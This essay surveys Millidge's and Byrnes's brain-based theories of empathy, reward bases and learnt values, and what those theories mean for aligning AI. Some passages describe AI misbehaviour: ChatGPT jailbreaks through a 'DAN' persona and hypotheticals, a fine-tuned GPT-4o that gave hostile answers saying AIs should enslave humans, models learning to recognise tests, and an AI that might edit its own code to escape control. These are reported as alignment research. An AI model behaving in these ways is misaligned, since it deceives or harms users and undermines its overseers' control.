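Byrnes had raised an earlier version of the objection in the comments on Millidge's post, using chocolate instead of tofu. Millidge replied that people often lose empathy with age and repeated exposure. Millidge suggested that where empathy lasts, the brain passes the signal to another region that distinguishes friends from enemies and then issues a real reward or punishment. Millidge also agreed with another commenter that the effect would probably disappear if training worked against it, and offered it only as a starting point that designers could strengthen.

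This concedes most of Byrnes's argument. Overlapping codes may provide a basis for concern for others, but lasting concern needs a further mechanism. An AI will not have that mechanism unless its designers build it or its training rewards the same behaviour.

Byrnes proposed such a mechanism in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). One part of the brain learns to read a person's own feelings from the cortex's concepts of those feelings, but it learns only while the person is attending to their own body. Innate detectors for cues such as faces and voices briefly turn attention away from the body. The feeling concepts active at that moment describe the other person, and the same part of the brain reads them without learning from them. In the toy model, this amounts to updating *a* only when "self" is 1, so *a* stays at −1 however many other people the agent watches.

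The circuit then turns this reading into actual reward. A friend's pain produces punishment and an enemy's pain produces reward, and the effect is larger when the other person seems important. When a friend is hurt, the rest of the brain now predicts a reward of −1 and receives it, so there is no error to correct.

*Social drives 1* (2025), also by Byrnes, uses spiders to explain why the generalisation has to happen before the reward signal. The brainstem can detect a spider in view but cannot directly detect one behind you. If only visible spiders caused punishment, you would learn to close your eyes. A predictor that triggers punishment whenever you believe a spider is near keeps you afraid even when you can't see it. In the same way, the thought of a distant friend suffering can be unpleasant in itself.

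Byrnes divides the circuit's output into four kinds of reward. Sympathy reward comes from a friend's happiness, and schadenfreude reward comes from an enemy's suffering. When the other person is also thinking about you, the rewards come from winning a friend's approval or provoking an enemy. Even sympathy has a drawback, since it rewards people for looking away from suffering, or for deciding that the sufferer is an enemy or hardly a person. An AI with a similar reward could learn to do the same.

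Byrnes calls this circuit speculative and doesn't know which neurons would set the switch between friend and enemy. He cites a 2014 experiment in which rats freed only the trapped companions they were friendly towards, but notes that a simpler mechanism, such as an innate liking for the squeak of a happy rat, might explain why rats help. His objection to Millidge requires only that the brain keeps learning, so it doesn't depend on the circuit being right.

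### Hunger as a way to steer a trained agent

*Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* (2023) presents Millidge's second argument. When an animal is short of food, its hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, makes food more desirable, and the effect fades as the animal eats. A policy trained on one reward may be useless for another, so an agent that runs on learnt habits should need retraining when its reward changes in this way. Yet a hungry animal looks for food at once.

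Mammals may adjust their behaviour to their needs by planning in the cortex, but insects also do this, and they have no cortex. Millidge concluded that there must be a simple learning algorithm that lets an outside system change a trained agent's goals. Engineers could then build their own control loops to limit how hard an AI pursues an objective or to correct a reward function that turns out to be wrong.

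Several commenters proposed a simpler explanation, in which the animal learns a single policy that takes hunger as one of its inputs. On this view, "eat when hungry" is the same kind of rule as "brake when the light is red", and nothing changes the animal's goals from outside. Millidge accepted that this happens but thought it couldn't explain how an animal responds correctly to a need it has never felt before.

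### Separate values for food and water

Millidge's own explanation is the reward-basis model, which Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, published in full. It splits reward into parts r_i, such as food and water, and gives each a weight m_i that reflects the animal's current need:

r(s) = Σ m_i r_i(s).

The animal learns a separate value function V_i for each part, using the usual prediction error. For a fixed policy, the total value is simply the weighted sum

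V(s) = Σ m_i V_i(s),

because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. When the animal becomes thirsty, it changes the weights and has new values immediately.

Suppose an animal stands at a fork. The left path leads to a valley with a bush worth 10 units of food and a spring worth 10 units of water, but the animal has time to visit only one. The right path leads to a puddle worth 4 units of water. The animal formed its habits while hungry, so in the valley it always goes to the bush. It therefore values the left path at 10 for food and 0 for water, and the right path at 0 for food and 4 for water.

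With a weight of 1 on food and 0 on water, the animal goes left. When thirst reverses the weights, left is worth 0 and right is worth 4, so it turns right without any new learning. That is better than following its old habit, but going left and drinking from the spring would be better still. The value of 0 for water on the left is correct only for an animal that always goes to the bush.

The formula therefore has a limit that matters for control. The best value under new weights is

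V*(s) = max_π Σ m_i V_i^π(s),

where π ranges over all policies, and the best π can change whenever the weights do. In the post, Millidge wrote that picking the action with the highest combined value gives an optimal policy. In general it gives only an improvement on the old one.

Millidge and colleagues tested the model in a 6 × 6 grid with three kinds of object, only one valuable at a time. When the valuable object changed, their agent adapted much faster than one with a single value function. It did about as well as the successor representation, an older method that learns which states tend to follow which. Their agent stored 108 numbers, while the older method stored 1,296. Both methods still needed some retraining after each change. The researchers attributed this to imperfect estimates, but habits suited to the previous object could have the same effect.

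The model predicts that different dopamine neurons should respond to different kinds of reward. Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings of 19 dopamine neurons from one monkey that had learnt to associate pictures with juice or banana. All 19 responded to how much the monkey valued the reward, and in 7 the response also depended on whether it was juice or banana. One neuron fired less than usual at the picture for the larger portion of banana, the monkey's second-favourite reward. Most neurons seemed to carry a mixture of signals. These results support the idea of separate reward channels, but the sample is very small, and separate channels alone don't show that the brain reweights them as the model requires.

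### The salt experiment

Millidge relied most on an experiment by Robinson and Berridge (2013), *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, which the post miscredits to "Morrison and Berridge". Robinson and Berridge taught rats that when one metal lever slid into the cage, water as salty as the Dead Sea would be squirted into their mouths. A second lever predicted sugar water and a third predicted nothing. The rats learnt to nibble the sugar lever and to retreat from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

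After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic severe salt deficiency, a state the animals had never been in. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, then sniffed and nibbled it, even though they had always found such salty water disgusting. Their behaviour towards the other two levers didn't change. Once their salt levels had recovered, the rats lost much of their interest in the salt lever.

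A single learnt value can't explain this, because the value of the salt lever had always been negative. A policy that takes salt deficiency as an input can't easily explain it either, because the rats had never experienced salt deficiency before.

One commenter on Millidge's post took the result as evidence that the rat plans by imagining the salt and how it would feel. Millidge thought an algorithm without planning was more likely, because the response is so basic that lower brain regions could produce it alone. The scientists closest to the experiment lean towards the commenter's view. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, argue that the rats must have used a model, because they had to know that the lever predicted *salt* and not just something nasty. But this model can be very simple. The lever may just call up the sensation of salt, which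 the brain then evaluates according to its current needs, without searching through possible futures.

That is close to the reward-basis explanation. In their simulation of the experiment, Millidge and colleagues assumed that rats have an innate channel for the amount of salt they expect, whose weight can change from negative to positive. In both accounts, the animal stores how much salt is coming separately from how good salt is. The accounts differ over outcomes for which evolution provided no channel. Dayan and Berridge cite experiments in which animals changed their response to a cue after the particular food it predicted had lost its value. A general food channel could not single out one food, so reward bases can't be the whole explanation.

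The same restriction would apply to an AI. Its operators could adjust only the kinds of reward that its designers had separated before training. If the original reward function left something out, changing the weights would not add it.

### What combines linearly

Millidge came to see reward bases as a crude rediscovery of linear reinforcement learning, a theory that Emanuel Todorov and others developed between about 2007 and 2012. According to Millidge's post, a linear combination of two policies in this theory is optimal for the same linear combination of their rewards. That would remove the fixed-policy limit, but Todorov's result differs from the post's description.

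In Todorov's setting, the agent has a default way of behaving, p, and pays a cost for departing from it, measured by the KL divergence. The best value then satisfies

V(s) = r(s) + log Σ p(s′|s) e^{V(s′)},

where the sum runs over possible next states. This equation isn't linear in V. It becomes linear if one works with z = e^V instead:

z(s) = e^{r(s)} Σ p(s′|s) z(s′).

Suppose two tasks differ only in the rewards at their end points, f₁ and f₂. A weighted sum of their solutions, z = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂, is optimal for a task whose final reward f satisfies e^f = w₁e^{f₁} + w₂e^{f₂}. So the rewards combine linearly only after exponentiation.

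The difference can change what an agent does. For example, suppose an animal is equally hungry and thirsty and can choose between bread, a melon and a stream. The last column of the table gives Todorov's combination with both weights at one half.

| Destination | Food task | Water task | Average of the rewards | Todorov's combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | 4 | 0 | 2 | 3.3 |
| Melon | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
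| Stream | 0 | 4 | 2 | 3.3 |

If the default is to choose at random, the best policy for the average reward picks the melon 58 per cent of the time. An equal mixture of the food policy and the water policy picks it only 27 per cent of the time. The mixture satisfies one need or the other well, but the animal needs something that serves both. Reward bases add the rewards themselves, but only for a fixed policy, so neither result meets all of the post's requirements.

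A commenter raised a different problem with combining policies. A driver at a junction might have good reasons to turn either left or right, but averaging the two movements would steer the car somewhere in between. This objection holds for averaging muscle commands, but Todorov's method averages probabilities, so the driver makes one turn or the other. Each policy also gains influence as the car moves towards that policy's goal, which helps the driver to commit. Reward bases avoid the problem by adding up values before choosing an action. Another commenter noted that the basal ganglia probably do something similar when they let one movement plan through and suppress its rivals.

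Millidge hoped that large neural networks might be close enough to linear for such methods to work approximately. Millidge cited experiments in which mixtures of learnt policies performed well, but called the evidence at large scale speculative.

Even a precise control is useful only while people can operate it. One commenter pointed out that an AI with real autonomy would pursue whatever goals it had at the time. Millidge answered that people very rarely refuse to follow their basic bodily needs, even though the circuits behind those needs are far simpler than the cortex they steer. But people can't easily rewire their hypothalamus, and Millidge guessed in a footnote that many would remove these circuits if they could, to enjoy pleasure that never wore off. A capable AI might be able to edit its own code, so the human example offers little reassurance about how it would behave.

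## Human values as learnt concepts, in brains and language models

Hunger and empathy account for only some of what people call their values. The hypothalamus has no sensor for justice, yet people give up money, careers and sometimes their lives for it. In a long post on the computational anatomy of human values, published in April 2023, Millidge tried to explain how a brain driven by rewards like food can come to care about an idea.

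Millidge thought that most such values are concepts, which the cortex learns by prediction, mainly from what other people say and write. A reward model then gives the concepts a positive or negative valence, and practice turns some of them into habits of thought. A language model trained on human writing should acquire much the same concepts. Alignment researchers usually ask how to give an AI any goal at all and leave human values for later. Millidge thought the two questions should be considered together, because it may be easier to give an AI a goal it already understands.

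### The brain as a language-model agent

In Millidge's account, the sensory areas of the cortex compress input from the eyes and ears into a latent space, and the language areas do the same for speech and text. The hippocampus stores memories of the person's own life, which give the world model a sense of self. The basal ganglia learn from reward which actions to take. Small clusters of dopamine neurons act as reward models, with input from the brainstem, the hypothalamus and the cortex. The prefrontal cortex maintains a goal and directs the other areas through many steps of thought.

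| Part of the brain | Its job | Counterpart in a language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory and language cortex | Learns a world model by prediction | The pretrained model |
| Hippocampus | Stores and retrieves personal memories | Retrieval from a database, scratch pads |
| Basal ganglia | Learn a policy and a value function from reward | The policy that reinforcement learning produces |
| Dopamine clusters | Estimate how rewarding a state is | The reward model that developers fit to human ratings |
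| Prefrontal cortex | Learns to steer the world model over many steps | A controller that learns how to prompt the model |

Millidge explicitly makes the comparison for the cortex, hippocampus and prefrontal cortex. The other two rows follow from the roles Millidge gives the regions they cover. The controller would handle a long sum, for instance, by prompting the model for one step at a time and keeping track of the partial result. Reasoning models now do the work of both controller and model in one network, by writing out their working.

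Millidge warned that the post goes far beyond established science and is almost certainly wrong in many details, but thought it was probably right about the broad division of labour. The post uses "prefrontal cortex" for several regions that seem to work together, and Millidge was least certain about how they work. It barely discusses the cerebellum, because Millidge found it too confusing.

In the comments, Steven Byrnes questioned two of Millidge's labels. Millidge had described the prefrontal cortex as learning how to learn. Byrnes replied that finding out that flashcards work happens in the same way as finding out that flattering vain, powerful people works, and nobody would call the second discovery "learning to learn". Millidge agreed that there was little difference. Byrnes also asked why the dopamine clusters should count as reward models rather than as the source of the reward itself.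 Millidge didn't answer, but the question matters because if the clusters mostly pass on rewards fixed by innate circuits, those circuits ultimately determine what a person values.

### How a concept comes to matter

Primary rewards are strong when a person is hungry or in danger, but in rich countries most people are neither for most of the day. Millidge argued that when these rewards are weak, people fall back on what they *should* do, which their world model infers from everything it has learnt about how people in their culture behave.

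The brain can act on that answer without any reward. It takes "I am doing the right thing" as given and uses its world model to fill in the actions that fit. Decision transformers, a type of machine-learning system, choose actions in a similar way. They learn from sequences of actions labelled with the reward that followed. To act, they take a high reward as given and generate the actions that usually go with one.

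A slower route runs through the dopamine system. The cortex sends signals to the dopamine clusters, so it can influence the rewards that train it. In Millidge's example, a person sees a photograph of a snake and the cortex overrides an innate alarm. If the cortex can cancel a reward, it might also supply one when a person lives up to a concept such as fairness. Parents and friends help by praising conduct that fits the concept and by linking the concept to words like "good" that already have a positive valence.

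Psychologists have no settled account of this process either. In *Cultural Incentive Learning*, Rigoli (2025) says that research has neglected how culture shapes people's values, and proposes a framework that draws on conditioned reinforcement and imitation. Millidge's account includes close counterparts to both. But Rigoli's framework is also a proposal, so the similarity shows only that someone outside machine learning finds the idea plausible.

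### How valence spreads

As in Millidge's theory of empathy, the reward model scores an unfamiliar concept by its position in the latent space. Take the simplest case, in which a concept is a vector c and the reward model is a set of weights w, so that the concept's valence is

R(c) = w · c.

Suppose a voter likes low taxes, with a valence of 1, and has no opinion about nuclear power, with a valence of 0. The voter's friends and favourite newspapers keep mentioning the two together. Predictive learning moves the code for nuclear power 30 per cent of the way towards the code for low taxes. The valence of nuclear power is now 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, so the voter has begun to like it without hearing an argument for it or getting any reward from it.

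Millidge used this mechanism to explain why political opinions cluster even when they have no logical connection. The blogger Scott Alexander had described the pattern in 2014. Millidge thought it odd that nobody at the time had connected it to word2vec, a program released in 2013 that turns words into vectors. In word2vec, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The same mechanism would explain why propaganda works by repetition. Any system should be vulnerable in the same way if it keeps learning by prediction, scores concepts with a learnt reward model and seldom gets direct feedback.

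That last condition protects the argument from Byrnes's objection to Millidge's theory of empathy, which was that experience corrects valence that has spread by mistake. Few voters feel effects that they could trace back to an energy policy.

Closeness can't be the whole explanation, though. "Good" and "evil" appear in the same kinds of sentence, and programs like word2vec tend to place opposites near each other. In the formula, a concept gains valence only if it moves in the direction that w measures, so moving towards a neighbour may not change its valence. Millidge doesn't explain in the post when repetition will move a concept in that direction.

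### Why values conflict and change

The formula allows a person's values to change in two ways. New information can change c, as when someone joins a different social circle, and new rewards can change w. Habits of thought and the simpler habits that the basal ganglia learn from primary rewards each change at their own pace. All of these can conflict. Someone can sincerely believe in thrift and still buy expensive shoes, because the belief is a concept in the cortex and the shopping is a policy that past rewards have reinforced. Millidge argues more generally that no part of the brain holds a fixed utility function that learning cannot change.

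Millidge concluded that moral philosophers who look for one coherent system behind human judgements are bound to fail, like linguists who try to capture every idiom of a language in a formal grammar. Byrnes preferred the weaker claim that there was no particular reason to expect success, and Millidge accepted that failure isn't logically certain.

One commenter thought Millidge had described average people and overlooked determined ones, such as athletes and company founders. The commenter claimed to be pursuing their own coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for what someone would want if they knew more and thought faster. Millidge replied that the brain has no reward sensor for it. The commenter had learnt of the idea through language and cared about it without being able to say exactly what it contained.

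This is the best example in the exchange. It shows that people can become strongly attached to something very far from any primary reward. It does not show where the motivation comes from, which is what Byrnes and Millidge disagree about most.

### What Millidge saw in ChatGPT

To Millidge, some of ChatGPT's responses in early 2023 looked like valence spreading between neighbouring concepts, as it does in people. ChatGPT would write a heroic song about Joe Biden but refused to write one about Donald Trump. OpenAI hadn't published the model's training data, but Millidge doubted that human raters had scored songs about either man. He thought it more likely that the model had learnt a general direction in its latent space, from Democrat and good to Republican and bad, and had placed the songs along it. ChatGPT also resisted calling the English or the French indigenous to Europe, apparently because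 "indigenous" had taken on a political meaning.

These are anecdotes, and a written policy on public figures could have produced the refusals about Trump. The examples still illustrate the kind of generalisation Millidge had in mind, in which a little feedback on some topics had apparently given the model a consistent attitude to many others.

Jailbreaks showed that the attitude was shallow. Users could get round it by asking the model to play a character called DAN, or by wrapping a request in layers of hypotheticals. Millidge pointed out that a model must understand heroes well to write a convincing villain, so learning about human values also teaches it how to violate them. A language model has no protected memory to keep its identity stable, and it follows whatever scenario its prompt sets up. Millidge expected that some prompt could always override its training.

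### Three problems and three worlds

If this picture is right, alignment consists of three problems. The AI must have concepts of human values that are close to people's own. Training must make it want to act on those concepts. And the result must withstand optimisation pressure from people trying to manipulate the AI and from parts of the AI that search for whatever its reward model scores highly. Millidge added, more speculatively, that the values of a rapidly self-improving AI must also survive the AI's reflection on them.

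Millidge expected language models to learn human concepts of value as they scaled, because larger models are better at predicting human writing, which often discusses values. One commenter suspected that a powerful model might predict people using concepts that nobody could understand. Millidge replied that it might learn some concepts like that, but that it would also learn people's own concepts because people discuss them in the training data.

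Millidge was least sure about the problem of motivation. In another LessWrong comment, posted under the name beren, Millidge wrote that value concepts already exist in the pretrained model and "merely have to be given primacy". The difficulty is credit assignment. When the AI earns a reward for an honest answer, the reward could be due to the answer's honesty, its polite tone or some quirk of the question. Millidge thought this might become easier with scale, since a capable model has a clearer concept of honesty that training can target, and developers can tell it in plain language why it earned the reward. But nobody knew whether training on human ratings strengthened existing concepts or added new ones.

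How well developers must solve these problems depends on the margin for error, and Millidge sketched three possibilities. If the margin is wide, an AI whose values differ somewhat from people's still cooperates and accepts correction, and developers can more or less ask it to be aligned. If the margin is thin, small differences lead the AI to seek power, so developers must choose its data with great care, monitor it closely and keep it from becoming vastly superhuman. If there is no margin, any mismatch is fatal. Millidge thought that alignment would then be impossible, because no two people have exactly the same concepts, and that the only hope would be never to build such powerful systems.

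Millidge took early language models as evidence that the margin was wide or at least thin, but warned that they weren't yet agents. A wide margin also carries a risk because, as one commenter observed, if developers can simply ask for an AI with good values, someone else can ask for one with terrible values. Millidge agreed and said that only governance could deal with that.

### Whether an AI can do without the drives

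Innate drives often push people away from the values they profess, and Millidge blamed these drives for most of what makes people dangerous, including the pursuit of power. Millidge was optimistic about aligning AI because developers don't have to copy the drives. They can instead train an AI on what people write about values, so that it will "truly be as we say, not as we do".

The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit made the most sustained criticism. He argued that evolution selected for reproduction as well as eating, and so produced drives such as status-seeking that stay active in people who are well fed. Byrnes likewise put impressing one's friends in the same category as eating when hungry. Millidge agreed that status brings primary reward, but said people seek it by living up to whatever their culture admires, so the same drive can produce very different behaviour in different cultures.

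Kulveit also quoted from his earlier post, *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, which describes the mind as a set of interacting subsystems, only one of which explains itself in words. An AI that learnt its values from that subsystem might absorb social norms, and ideas that happen to spread well, instead of what the whole person wants. For example, a compassionate person can adopt an ideology that redirects their compassion into recruiting more members. Millidge thought that this was not necessarily bad, because people adopt an outside goal only if it channels a motive they already have. His reply is sensible, but it implies that the ideology gets its power from innate motives, which Millidge wanted to leave out of AI.

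Kulveit also doubted that Millidge's account of values would survive reflection. Millidge had noted that many people wish they acted less on instinct and more on plans, but Kulveit guessed that plenty would prefer the opposite. Millidge was unsure, and restricted the approach to near-term systems that aren't rapidly rewriting themselves.

Byrnes saw no reason to give words a special role, since people can value one meaning of a word and not another, and some struggle to put their values into words. Millidge answered that he meant "linguistic" to cover abstract concepts in general, which language compresses and shapes. This broader meaning makes the theory of human values more plausible but the comparison with language models a little weaker, because a model trained on text gets only as much of a concept as people manage to write down.

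### Byrnes's alternative

Byrnes agrees that adults have learnt values with no direct link to food or pain. His example is his own wish to act with integrity even when he is sure that nobody would catch him doing otherwise. But he disagrees with Millidge about what makes such values motivating. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like AGI* (2023), he attributes a person's likes and dislikes to a lifetime of updates driven by reward calculations centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem. He therefore wants to study those calculations. Millidge called this their strongest disagreement, and preferred to study the latent space and the reward models in the cortex.

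In the same post, Byrnes makes a proposal that sounds a lot like Millidge's, as both think that motivation can attach to a learnt concept. If someone could intervene in a person's brain and give the concept of the moon a high enough valence, the person's goals and plans would gradually centre on the moon. Byrnes suggests that engineers could do the same with a brain-like AI and the concept of "human flourishing".

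In late 2025, Byrnes developed the innate side of his account further. He used the approval reward in his theory of social drives, a reward for believing that other people think well of you, to explain both status-seeking and the enforcement of norms. He thinks leadership is attractive because people have one innate drive to feel liked or admired and another to feel feared, not because they have an innate drive to lead. He pointed to this work again in a comment on *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, which argues that evolution made an abstract concept, status, into a long-term target, and that people use their intelligence to work out what it means in each environment.

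If Byrnes is right, children take on the values around them because of approval reward. An AI without it could read about integrity and understand it fully, yet have no wish to act on it. Leaving out the innate drives would then remove the mechanism that leads people to adopt cultural values. Millidge could answer that developers can reward acting with integrity directly, as they try to do when they train models on human ratings. The question would then be whether that kind of reward produces lasting values or only conduct that raters like.

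In the 2023 thread, Byrnes attributed much of the disagreement to different forecasts. He expected language models to level off before they became truly dangerous, and researchers to move to systems that keep learning from reward after release. He wrote that he would probably stop studying the hypothalamus if he shared what he took to be Millidge's forecast. Millidge thought their forecasts were closer than Byrnes suggested, and expected systems with a language model at the centre and a large amount of reinforcement learning around it. Reasoning models fit that description well, and they make Byrnes's question more pressing because reward shapes much more of their behaviour than it did in earlier language models.

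### Evidence on attaching motivation to concepts

Several later studies are relevant to whether training can make a model act on the value concepts it has. None was designed to test Millidge's theory, and most of the training used no separate reward model of the kind Millidge describes in the brain.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. On a set of unrelated open questions, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, and sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans. Another copy, trained on the same code but with requests explaining that it was for a security class, stayed well behaved. The difference must therefore lie in what the code implied about the assistant's intentions.

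Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied the internal features of such models in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. The feature that best controlled the effect also responded to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. In this case, fine-tuning had strengthened a concept already learnt in pretraining, which bears on the question that Millidge left open. A few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour. The result supports Millidge's view of how training generalises, but it is hardly reassuring, because a small, narrow dataset can make a bad persona dominant as easily as a good one.

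The most encouraging evidence comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), in which Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misconduct on one test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Giving advice and acting are different behaviours, so the improvement probably came from something they share, such as a concept of what is right. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did stories about AIs behaving well. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved results on that test but not on separate audits. This is roughly what one would expect from Millidge's point about credit assignment. A model can learn to recognise the test from examples that merely resemble it, and including reasons helps by showing the model which concept matters.

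OpenAI's experiment with documents about AI behaviour had much weaker results, since the effect was mostly limited to questions that resembled the documents. If reading the documents had made the model care about good conduct as such, its behaviour should have changed wherever the concept applied. This narrow change suggests that the model learnt how to answer such questions, even though it may understand good conduct perfectly well.
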